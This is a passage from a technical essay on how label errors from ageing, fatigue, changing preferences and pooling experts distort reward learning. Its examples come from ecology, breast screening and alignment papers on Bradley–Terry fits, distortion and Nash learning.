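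Ageing has the opposite effect. *Observer aging and long-term avian survey data quality* (Farmer, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) used data from an Ontario bird atlas and the Breeding Bird Survey. In the atlas, observers over 50 were significantly less likely than observers under 40 to detect 13 of 43 species, and were not significantly more likely to detect any of the others. For the Breeding Bird Survey, the paper grouped species by their songs and estimated how counts change over an observer's years of service. In the groups with significant declines, counts fell by 34% to 67% over 39 years, or roughly 1% to 3% a year.

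Hearing loss may explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because the largest decline was in a group with low-pitched songs. It is also hard to tell whether counts fell because observers aged or because there were fewer birds. Separating the two would take repeated counts by different people at the same place, and Farmer and colleagues note that such data do not exist. Instead, they used other observers in the same region to estimate the real population change. They excluded regions where the correlation between observers' length of service and the calendar year was above 0.7, but even at 0.6 the two are partly confounded.

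The survey's trend models include terms for some of these effects. Link, Sauer and Niven (2020), in *Model selection for the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, compared four models for 548 species, which all have the form

log(expected count) = γ + ω + η·f + ε.

Here γ is the abundance of the species in that region and year, which the survey is meant to estimate. The observer effect ω is constant for each observer on each route and measures how many more or fewer birds that person counts than others would. The first-year effect is η, and f is 1 in an observer's first year on the route and 0 afterwards. The last term, ε, is the remaining scatter.

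The model assumes that each observer detects the same share of the birds every year after the first. If every observer missed another 1% of the birds each year, the counts on each route would fall by 1% a year until the observer was replaced. The new observer's ω would then absorb most of the jump in the counts, and the model would estimate a decline in birds when only the observers' hearing or attention had declined.

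An expert panel that scores wetlands for 20 years has the same problem. A constant for each expert corrects for strict and lenient members, and a first-year term corrects for beginners. But a slow change in scoring that most members share will look like a change in the wetlands.

### Fatigue within a session

Ecologists have little data on whether people label worse when they are tired, though it seems obvious that they do. According to the review *Errors in aerial survey count data*, researchers have named observer fatigue, sun glare and vegetation as reasons why people miss animals from the air. In one set of surveys, an observer missed about 36% of what a colleague on the same side of the aircraft recorded, but that figure doesn't separate tiredness from the other causes.

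Studies of image labelling are no clearer. In *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, online volunteers who annotated more pictures of dried plants were more accurate. They may have learned as they worked, or the better volunteers may have stayed longer. In *Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data*, participants spent about 1% less time on each successive image, which boredom and practice explain equally well.

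Short sessions can also be a problem. In *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities*, annotators were less consistent when they split their work into many short sessions. They found the first few records of every session unusually slow, and felt that their understanding of the task had faded after a two-week gap. Agreement rose once they worked in a computer laboratory, but the researchers had also added a tutorial and a supervisor, so longer sessions may not explain the improvement.

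Breast screening has far more data. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers 360 experts and the mammograms of 1.07 million women. Experts read up to 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes, and they did not find fewer cancers as they went on.

Experts' thresholds may still move during a session. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) analyzed more than 170,000 cases read by seven readers. Their recall rate, the share of women they called back for more tests, was 2.3% higher for the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than for the next ten. The readers could have been more cautious just after the break rather than more tired later.

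Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for falling accuracy in individual people. They used records from 2,571 online workers, who each named the object in 200 small images with known answers. Eighteen workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second hundred images than on the first, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. The other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the drops.

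One of the 18 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and then fully recovered. These look like real lapses, but the 18 are only 0.7% of the workforce, and a few of the smaller drops may be chance. A worker who is right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of showing such a drop even if their underlying accuracy stays the same. Labeling 200 easy images is also much less work than a day of scoring wetlands.

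Mou and colleagues cite stronger evidence from radiology. In a workshop study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. This drop alone could mean that they became more cautious and flagged more cases without becoming worse at telling healthy cases from diseased ones.

Fatigue can affect labels, but large, general losses of accuracy are not well established, especially in ecology. A developer should measure its effect on the actual task by repeating some items, unannounced, near the start and end of sessions.

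### How guessing distorts a reward

Suppose a tired expert guesses on 20% of comparisons. A pair on which the expert would otherwise choose a 90% of the time then gives

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap shrinks from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. The reward understates how much better the better item is, but still ranks it higher. Evenly spread guesses leave any preference above 50% still above 50%, so they do not change the order if there are enough labels.

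The learned ranking can change if the expert always judges some items late. Suppose the expert compares two wetlands with the same reference site. The expert judges wetland A in the morning. Its true gap over the reference site is 1.80, and it wins 86% of the time. Wetland B has a true gap of 2.20, but the expert judges it at the end of the day, when 20% of the answers are guesses. The guesses lower its estimated gap to 1.52, so the learned reward ranks A above B.

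Fatigue distorts scores differently if the expert falls back on a habitual mark. If 20% of late scores are an automatic 3 out of 5, a site that should score 5 averages 4.6 and one that should score 1 averages 1.4. A system trained on these scores would undervalue the best late sites and overvalue the worst.

Giving each expert the items in a different random order prevents most of this, and shuffling a preference dataset takes almost no effort. In British breast screening, two specialists examine each batch of mammograms in the same order, so if they tire, both are tired when they examine the same women's mammograms. The trial described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* tests whether they would detect more cancers if they used different orders.

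If the guessing rate g is known, the true preference can also be recovered from the observed one:

true share = (observed share − g/2) / (1 − g).

In the example, this gives (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Christiano and colleagues' constant 10% allowance for random answers is a simple version of this correction. A better one would let g depend on how long the expert has been working.

### Changing preferences

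Unlike an estimate of a fish's age, a person's view of what matters can change without being wrong at either time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

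The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were less stable for pairs with more trade-offs. A rate of 20% is quite high, because someone who answered by tossing a coin on six occasions would depart from their more common answer only 34% of the time on average.

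Some of this was probably more than momentary wavering. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. With only 60 answers per session, the models would differ somewhat even for a person who never changed. That difference should not depend on the time between sessions, but agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.12).

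For the 153 people whose answers and models were least stable, models trained on one session made more mistakes the later the test questions came. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. The error would have stayed level if these people had been equally inconsistent throughout, so either their preferences changed or their answers became more erratic.

These people were also harder to predict overall. Models trained on their own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the most stable group's answers. Erratic answers in the test data raise the measured error of even a perfect model, so this gap may overstate how far the models missed these people's preferences.

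Participants with more stable answers changed differently, relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been saving effort, or may have worked out what they cared about most. A developer should prefer their earlier, fuller judgments in the first case and their later ones in the second. A developer cannot tell which case applies from the choices alone, but bringing people back after a long rest might help, since anyone who had been saving effort should start using the dropped features again.

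Raters' standards can also change because the system they are judging improves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who had watched an AI agent learn three simple games and rated its behaviour continuously for five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward a beginner for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal, so the same behaviour earns a high score early and a low one later.

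Their direct evidence for a rising standard is mostly visual. Plots of the data and pairs of near-identical clips from different times show people giving very different scores to similar behaviour. The scores were therefore inconsistent, but random inattention would produce similar plots. To show a rising standard, one would have to check whether the later of two matching clips usually got the lower score.

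One remedy for changing leniency is to compare only scores that a person gave close together. The method turns ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, into 45 comparisons, and counts two scores as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the range. If each score is the true reward plus the person's current leniency, r(x) + b_t, then b_t cancels out of each comparison because it is nearly the same for two scores given so close together.

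With the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, this produced better agents than training on the raw scores in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse in one game. Removing the five-second limit lowered performance, which is indirect evidence that scores from different times were not comparable.

But local comparisons cannot remove every kind of drift. If a person prefers exploring in the first minute and heading for the goal in the ninth, the comparisons within each minute will be consistent, but those from the first minute will contradict those from the ninth. A single reward fitted to both will be a compromise between the two standards.

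### Three models of change

A learning method can represent change over time as a change in the expert's reliability, in the reward itself, or in how the expert uses the scale.

| Model | What changes | Treatment of old labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing reliability | How closely answers follow a fixed reward | Less weight for labels from bad periods | Mistaking a new standard for carelessness |
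| Changing reward | What the expert prefers | Less weight as labels age | Forgetting preferences that still hold |
| Fixed scale with reference items | How strictly the expert marks | Full weight after correction | Correcting away something the expert has learned |

A model in which the expert's reliability changes over time suits fatigue. Mou and colleagues built a system that either classifies an image itself or passes it to a human, depending on how accurate the human is likely to be at that moment. They simulated humans whose accuracy followed the curves of three real workers. The system was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that did not account for time. Nearly all of this gain came from using the usual pattern of accuracy over a session, since removing information about whether the human's recent answers had been right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

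These gains are probably larger than most projects would see, because the researchers chose the three workers, out of 18, with the steepest falls. In a second test, on chest X-rays, they deliberately exaggerated the drift. The system also learned from images with known answers, which a panel judging the health of wetlands does not have.

If preferences themselves change, a common approach is discounting, which multiplies the weight of every old label by a factor such as 0.95 each time a new one arrives. The total weight is then

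1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20,

so however long the expert works, the model never has more than about 20 labels' worth of weight. A label loses half its weight after 14 newer ones. The weight is spread thinly over many labels, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 39 equally weighted labels. For a pair that an expert prefers 70% of the time, that leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 2,000 labels and no discounting, the margin would be 2 points. Discounting therefore does a lot of harm if the expert has not changed.

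The discount should also depend on elapsed time rather than the number of labels. If each new label multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.95, an expert who makes 200 judgments in a day leaves the previous day's labels with almost no weight. Few people change their values from one day to the next, so a discount per month or per year makes more sense for an expert panel.

People rarely change their minds about everything at once. An ecologist who comes to value rare species more may care about clean water exactly as before, but discounting reduces the weight of past evidence about both preferences at the same rate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) introduces a more selective method. When a prediction about a user is unusually wrong, the method lowers its confidence only in its estimates for the features involved in that prediction. In tests with artificial changes to users'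 preferences, it beat discounting and methods that use only recent data by 3 to 10 percentage points. How much it would help with real experts depends on whether their preferences change piecemeal.

Reference items allow a different approach, which keeps the old labels and corrects the new ones. Suppose an expert's score in year t is

score = a_t + b_t · r(x),

where r(x) is the site's value on the original scale, a_t is a shift and b_t is a stretch. In the first year, the expert gives a set of poor reference sites an average of 20 and a set of good ones 80. Ten years later, the same photographs get 20 and 68. Solving the two equations gives b = 0.8 and a = 4. A new site that scores 52 would therefore have scored (52 − 4)/0.8 = 60 on the original scale.

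Shifting or stretching the scores works if the expert still ranks the reference sites in the same order. If the expert used to rank dense meadows first and now ranks meadows with rare species first, no shift or stretch can reconcile the two sets of scores. A developer should check the order of the reference sites before correcting anything. A changed order suggests that the expert is applying different criteria, and the developer then has to choose between the old and new ones.

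### When everyone shifts together

If one panel member's judgments change and the others' do not, comparing their labels can identify who changed. The comparison fails when everyone's judgments shift in the same direction, as they might after a new textbook or a change in official guidance.

Suppose a panel scores a different set of wetlands every year, and the average falls from 60 to 54 over a decade. The wetlands may be six points worse, the experts may be six points stricter, or each change may account for half of the fall. If every site's value were lower and every expert's leniency higher by the same amount, the scores would be identical, so no statistical method can distinguish these explanations from the scores alone.

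A reference set of old photographs can answer this question. In *Varying image assessment of pecking injuries in Turkeys while performing repetitions*, three people labelled the same pictures of farmed turkeys several times. The paper reports that all three increasingly chose "no injury". Because the pictures stayed the same, the change came from the people labelling them. It is clearest for one person, whose share of "no injury" labels on the first set of pictures rose from 20% to 30% over three rounds. The other two hardly changed on that set, so the results are only weak evidence of a shared shift.

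Repeated items show that the experts have changed, but not how to model the change. Suppose experts used to prefer one photograph over another 90% of the time and now prefer it 82% of the time. They may be guessing on 20% of the pairs, or they may see less difference between the two photographs than they used to. Very easy pairs can help distinguish these explanations. If 20% of answers are guesses, no item can be preferred more than 90% of the time, whereas experts whose preferences have weakened would still agree almost unanimously about an extreme case.

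Choices alone cannot separate an expert's reliability, β, from the differences in value between options, so halving every expert's β predicts exactly the same choices as halving every difference in value. A model that attributes the change to reliability would keep the original reward, while one that attributes it to preferences would shrink the reward.

A reversal is even more ambiguous. A panel might favour dense cover over rare species in 70% of its choices for ten years, then favour rare species in 70% of its choices for the next two. The experts may have discovered that rare species help a meadow survive drought, their values may have changed, or they may all be following a new instruction from their agency. A reliability model fitted to the whole record would treat the first ten years as the truth, only because they contain more labels, and would mark the recent answers as mistakes.

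A developer needs information from outside the labels to separate these causes. Items with known answers can show whether the experts have become more accurate. Written reasons and a dated record of every change to the instructions can show what prompted a shift. It also helps to ask a few competent people who never saw the new guidance to judge the same items.

### The earlier judgment or the later one

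For questions of fact, the better judgment is the more accurate one, whenever the expert made it. If an ecologist has learned to recognise a sedge, adjusting the new labels to match the old scale would restore the old mistake. It is better to relabel the old photographs by the new standard, as Campana did with the cod. But later labels are not always better, since the bird observers improved after their first year and then seem to have got worse as they aged.

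When a person's values change, Keswani and colleagues leave open whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They argue that it depends on why the person changed. One argument for the later judgment is that it is the person's present view, and it would be odd to train a system built for someone on opinions they have given up. Another is that people often find out what they care about by facing many hard choices.

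The case for the earlier judgment is strongest when something other than reflection caused the change. An expert may have stopped reading the descriptions carefully, or a panel may have looked at an AI system's mediocre restoration plans for so long that mediocre plans now seem good. If the developer always follows the latest labels, the system's own plans will have lowered the standard by which it is judged.

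In Ji and Chen's games, someone who praises a beginner agent for wandering about and later marks it down for the same behavior may have wanted it to reach the goal all along. The early scores would then be encouragement, and the later ones closer to a judgment of the result. Asking people to score progress and outcome separately would avoid confusing the two.

The most direct solution is to ask the expert. After a rest, a researcher can show them an item they answered differently at different times, with the case for each answer, and ask which they now think is right. The researcher should not say which answer came first or that both were the expert's own, because people readily defend a choice they believe they made, as Wu's participants did. If the expert picks the later answer and gives a reason that also explains other changes in their labels, the change was probably considered. If they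 are equally happy with either answer, the reward should score the two options about the same.

This works only while the expert is still available. In Iceland, the earlier and later ages came from different people, and nobody can now ask a reader from the 1930s why they counted a faint ring as a year. When a panel's membership changes over time, choosing between early and late labels means choosing between experts. A developer who gives more weight to recent labels then gives more say to the current members, even if the earlier ones never changed their minds.

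## When pooling experts changes what is learned

Even if a developer gives every expert the same weight, the pooled reward may match none of their judgments. Four of the 20 brackish-water samples in the estuary study by Thompson and colleagues show how this happens. The eight experts gave them these labels, from 1 (undisturbed) to 4 (highly disturbed):

| Sample | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean |
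|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.38 |
| M02 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| M12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.38 |
| M17 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |

The mean for M02 rounds to 2, a category that only Expert E chose. M01 has nearly the same mean, so a reward based on means would imply that the two samples are about equally healthy. But Experts A to D all put M02 in a worse category than M01, Experts E to H all did the reverse, and six of the eight put the samples at least two categories apart. A Bradley–Terry fit to this four-to-four split gives the two samples equal scores.

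M17 has a worse mean than M01, even though four experts judged M01 worse and only three judged M17 worse. This is because those three (A, B and D) each rated M17 two categories worse, while three of the other four rated M01 only one category worse. Leaving out Expert B reverses the order, with means of 2.43 for M01 and 2.29 for M17. Expert B often disagreed with this panel, but nothing in the study shows that B was wrong.

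Following the majority on every pair doesn't work either. Ignoring ties, the experts judged M01 worse than M17 by four to three, M17 worse than M12 by three to two, and M12 worse than M01 by three to two. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so no set of scores can agree with all three. Such a cycle can occur even though each expert's own categories are consistent. The majorities are narrow, and a finer scale might have broken some of the ties.

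The four samples are not typical, and pooling causes no trouble for some others. Seven of the eight experts put M08 in the worst category. M07 and M16 have the two best means no matter which expert is left out, so a system that only had to find the healthiest sites would get the same answer from any seven of the experts. Pooling causes more trouble when the system has to choose among middling sites.

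### The order that a pooled fit produces

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an item wins against the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the current scores predict fewer wins for an item than the labels contain, raising its score improves the fit. If they predict too many, lowering it does. At the best fit the two match, so for every item a,

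average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))) = average over b of P(a over b).

The left side is the share of wins that the scores predict, and it rises with r_a. An item that wins a larger share of its comparisons must therefore have a higher score.

The result holds when there are enough labels to show the true win shares, the reward model can give every item any score, and pairs are random, so that every item faces the same mix of opponents. If pairs are not random, an item could win often just because it met weak opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for opponent strength, so its order can differ from the order of the raw win shares.

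To apply the result to the estuary data, we can turn the categories into comparisons and count a tie as half a win for each side:

| Sample | Share of comparisons won, all eight experts | Share won without Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| M12 | 57.9% | 53.8% |
| M01 | 55.3% | 50.8% |
| M17 | 53.0% | 58.3% |

With all eight experts, the pooled fit contradicts two of the three majorities. Without Expert B, the fit ranks M17 as the healthiest of the three instead of the least healthy. Uneven data do not explain the conflict with the majorities, because every pair has exactly eight judgments. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also reports that a pooled fit can contradict majorities when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

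These win shares also depend on the other 17 samples. In a fit to M01, M12 and M17 alone, all three would get the same score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two, so the pooled fit puts red first even though three of the five people prefer blue. Without green, which all five rank below red, blue would win by three to two.

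Adding copies of green would extend red's lead. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide what counts as close. In ecology, adding fifty photographs of similar mudflats to a dataset could reverse the ranking of two marshes even if no one's judgment of the marshes had changed.

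The Borda count has some merit. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours options with broad support over those that split a population. This might suit a panel looking for a compromise, though critics object that it rewards bland options.

Pooling can also give experts a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the three people who prefer blue falsely put red last, blue wins six comparisons, green five and red four. Experts on a small panel often know each other's views well enough to try this.

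If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the fit follows the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many head-to-head votes each item wins. M01, M12 and M17 would win one each. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that pooled fits are consistent with majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. But the "majority" is then only that evaluator's judgment, which doesn't protect the rest of a panel.

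In real reward models, the same parameters determine all the scores, so the condition that every item can have any score also fails. Suppose a simple model scores meadows only by plant cover, and most comparisons favour denser meadows. If every expert prefers a particular meadow to a slightly denser one because it has orchids, the model will still rank the denser meadow higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such failures can occur with the standard loss and many similar ones when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work extended the result to richer models and found that reweighting the loss can prevent the failure.

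### Consistent experts and strength of preference

Suppose five experts compare two plans for a wetland. Three of them value plan x at 1 and plan y at 0.9, so they are nearly indifferent. The other two value x at 0 and y at 1. The mean value is 0.6 for x and 0.94 for y, so y is much better on average.

If all five choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, the winner depends on how consistent they are:

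| β | The three choose x | The two choose x | Share for x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% |

At β = 1 the pooled labels favour y, the plan with the higher mean, but above a β of about 16 they favour x. The experts' values are the same in every row, so the labels favour the wrong plan only because the experts have become more consistent.

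This happens because how inconsistently experts choose indicates how strong their preferences are. At β = 1, the three experts choose x barely more than half the time, which shows that they hardly care, while the other two choose y almost three times out of four. At β = 20, the three choose x nearly nine times out of ten, but the other two can't show a proportionally stronger preference because their rate of choosing y can't exceed 100%.

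The shape of the Bradley–Terry curve explains the same thing. Near the middle it is almost a straight line, and the probability of choosing x is about

1/2 + β(u_x − u_y)/4,

where u_x and u_y are the expert's values for the two plans. Averaging a straight line over the experts gives the right answer for the mean. In this case the mean difference is −0.34, so the formula predicts that x wins 41.5% of comparisons at β = 1, close to the true 42.3%. Further out the curve flattens, and a difference of 1.0 moves the probability little more than a difference of 0.1 does.

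The error therefore depends on the spread of experts' preferences as well as their mean. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues, who found that pooled RLHF differs by a term reflecting this spread from a method based on the average of individual choice probabilities.

More labels of the same kind would not help. At β = 20, five experts who all valued x above y by 0.006 would also choose x 53% of the time. Their pooled labels would be identical to those of the original panel, for whom x is far worse than y on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that the option with the highest mean value cannot always be determined from comparisons that don't record who made them.

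Quality control can make the problem worse. If a developer asks each expert about the same pair five times and keeps only that expert's most common answer, the three will nearly always count as votes for x. This removes slips, but also the evidence that the three experts hardly cared. It would be better to keep every answer along with the expert's name, so that the developer can estimate how strongly each expert prefers x. For example, an expert who chooses x 88% of the time at β = 20 has a value gap of ln(0.88/0.12)/20, or about 0.1.

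Repeating the comparison can't measure how much the two experts who always choose y prefer it, because any large gap produces the same answers. The developer could instead ask them to compare both plans with intermediate ones, so that each gap is small enough for their answers to vary. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another clue, since people may take longer over choices they find close.

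All of this assumes that inconsistency comes from weak preferences. An expert who cares deeply but guesses when tired will look nearly indifferent and have less influence on the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled fit ranks items by their mean values when people's departures from the mean are independent from one item to the next and have the same distribution for every item. The wetland plans violate this condition, since the experts' values for x range from 0 to 1 and their values for y only from 0.9 to 1. The estuary samples probably violate it too, because M02 received all four categories and M08 only two, although a four-point scale compresses differences near its ends.

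Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A minority need that information badly. Pooled labels lead the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts the minority a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, since a system that caters to the people with the most extreme views could also be dangerous.

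### How large the loss can be

Distortion measures how much average benefit a method loses because it sees only comparisons. Let W(x) be the mean value of outcome x across a population, with everyone's values between 0 and 1, and let W(f) be the mean value of the outcomes that method f selects when it has unlimited comparisons. Then

distortion of f = the largest possible value of [ max over x of W(x) ] / W(f),

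where "largest possible" covers every population that fits the assumptions. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the wetland case at β = 20, the method selects x and the ratio is 0.94/0.6 = 1.57, but other populations can do worse.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values and that everyone has the same β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

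F(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 20. Someone who picks the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time has a β of about 4.6, which gives an F of 2.34.

Their proof uses a population in which no method can identify the best plan from the labels. In an example with β = 4.6 and a long list of plans, about 2.3% of people value one special plan at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special plan at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference exactly balances the large group's weak one, so the labels for every pair of plans split 50–50 and don't distinguish the special plan, even though its average value is 2.3 times that of any other.

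The stakes in this worst case are small in absolute terms. The special plan has an average value of 0.023 and the others 0.010, on a scale that goes up to 1. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when every option has little value to almost everyone.

The limit also matters less for a small panel when each label records which expert gave it. Gölz and colleagues point out that many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's values, apart from an added constant, and a method could then reach a distortion of 1. Eight experts with hundreds of labels each are much closer to this case than many people who each answer once. A developer who pools the experts' labels discards information that could have helped prevent the loss.

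The distortion from a pooled reward depends on how the developer uses it. If the system can choose any outcome, distortion is at most F(β)², which is about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, it can reach about β. Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion can grow exponentially with β under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A numerical version of their proof, with β = 10 and three plans, shows how this can happen. Of every 1,000 people, 999 value plan a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while one values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Plan c appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b, but the starting model almost never proposes it, and the penalty prevents training from changing that. The choice is therefore effectively between a and b.

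Nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c. Because one enthusiast favours b, it beats c in 0.10% of them, while a beats c in 0.06%. The fit therefore scores b higher, and training moves the system towards b. But b has an average value of 0.001 and a has 0.1, so the system loses 99% of the benefit it could have delivered. Direct comparisons, in which a would beat b 73% of the time, are too rare to change the fit.

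Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time, without reducing the comparisons to scores. In the example above, it would choose a from the direct comparisons. If M01, M12 and M17 were three plans, it would propose each a third of the time. Its distortion never exceeds F(β), with or without the penalty, which is the best possible guarantee when each person makes one comparison.

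Nash learning can't recover information that is missing from the labels, though. In the wetland case at β = 20, x wins 53% of comparisons, so Nash learning would also choose x.

### A defence of pooled rewards

The exponential loss arises because plan c dominates the comparisons but is nearly absent from the system's output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the mix of plans in the comparisons matches the mix in the output. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it does fairly well by average benefit. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

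In RLHF with clipped rewards, which cap extreme scores, distortion grows only in proportion to β when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When the two distributions differ, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. If a response is 100 times as common in one distribution as in the other, its log ratio is 4.6, and at 10,000 times it is only 9.2. Distortion therefore stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

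This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement alone makes RLHF collapse. It also gives developers a practical step, which is to collect comparisons of the system's current outputs. A reward for wetland restoration would be at greater risk if it were learned from old photographs of natural marshes but used to score engineered plans.

The defence is weaker than its plain-language summary suggests. According to the summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF with matching distributions can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. But a loss proportional to β is not small when experts are consistent. At β = 20, even the best method can lose a factor of ten in the worst case. The plans x and y also show that a pooled reward can choose the wrong outcome even when the distributions match. The theorem covers only average benefit, so it does not protect a minority.

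### Guarantees for each group

A system that can give different people different answers doesn't have to favor one group at another's expense. Suppose half the users value answer x at 1 and answer y at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Giving everyone the same answer yields an average value of 0.5, but a system that knows which group each user belongs to can raise the average to 1 by giving each user the answer they prefer.

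Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended Nash learning to this case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most F(β), measured against the best single mix for that group. The bound approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give, even if they disagree about all the others.

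One test used real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. It covered six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone. Ordinary Nash learning therefore did worse for that group than serving a coffee at random, which gave 1.12.

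Those simulated people never contradicted their own ratings, and in that case F(β) is infinite and the theory provides no guarantee. The figures were similar with β = 4, at 1.09 and 1.27. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and they included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the gain may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at ratings first.

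The guarantees assume that the developer defines the groups in advance and knows who belongs to each, both in training and in use. They also require many people. With eight experts who each make one comparison, the theorem's margin of error is larger than the largest possible difference between two options. The guarantees also don't help with a decision that everyone has to share, such as the water level of a wetland.

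### Whether experts' values share a scale

Every average in these calculations assumes that 0.1 means the same for one expert as for another. Comparisons can't establish this, because increasing an expert's β changes the labels in the same way as increasing the differences between their values. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all experts have the same β and that all values lie between 0 and 1.

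In the wetland case, which plan counts as better depends on that choice. Suppose x and y are the only plans, and the developer rescales each expert's values so that their worse plan gets 0 and their better one gets 1. Plan x then has a mean of 0.6 and y a mean of 0.4, so x, which seemed to be the wrong winner under the pooled labels at β = 20, is now the right one. Rescaling gives every expert an equal say but treats a slight preference the same as a strong one.

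The same question applies to the estuary scores. M01 and M17 received the same set of marks except for one, which was a 1 for M01 and a 2 for M17. If all the experts use the same scale, M17 therefore has the worse mean however the categories are spaced. But if one of Expert B's steps represents less than half the real difference of a step on the other experts' scale, M01 becomes the worse sample. The experts in this study used different baselines, so this is possible. However, B used only three of the four categories, which could equally mean that B's steps are larger.

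Distortion also depends on where zero sits on each scale. Adding 1 to every value in the wetland case would leave all the choices unchanged but reduce the ratio from 1.57 to 1.94/1.6, or 1.21. A distortion figure therefore means little unless zero is defined, for example as the value of the worst site anyone could imagine.

Shared reference sites, one very good and one very bad, give the experts' scales common end points, but the difference between the two sites may not matter equally to each expert. A developer who averages the experts' scores has to decide how much weight to give each expert's full range, and should state that decision instead of presenting the mean as a measurement.

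### When pooling is harmless and when it is not

If every expert has the same favourite outcome, a pooled fit will rank it first, however much they disagree about the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each expert is at least as likely to choose their favourite over any given opponent as to choose another outcome over that opponent. The shared favourite therefore has the highest average share of wins. This result requires random pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit the scores. Even then, the favourite may not be the best outcome, because the experts could all be wrong about a fact.

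In other cases, a developer can test whether pooling matters before training anything on the reward:

| What to measure | Pooling is probably harmless if | Pooling probably changes the result if |
|---|---|---|
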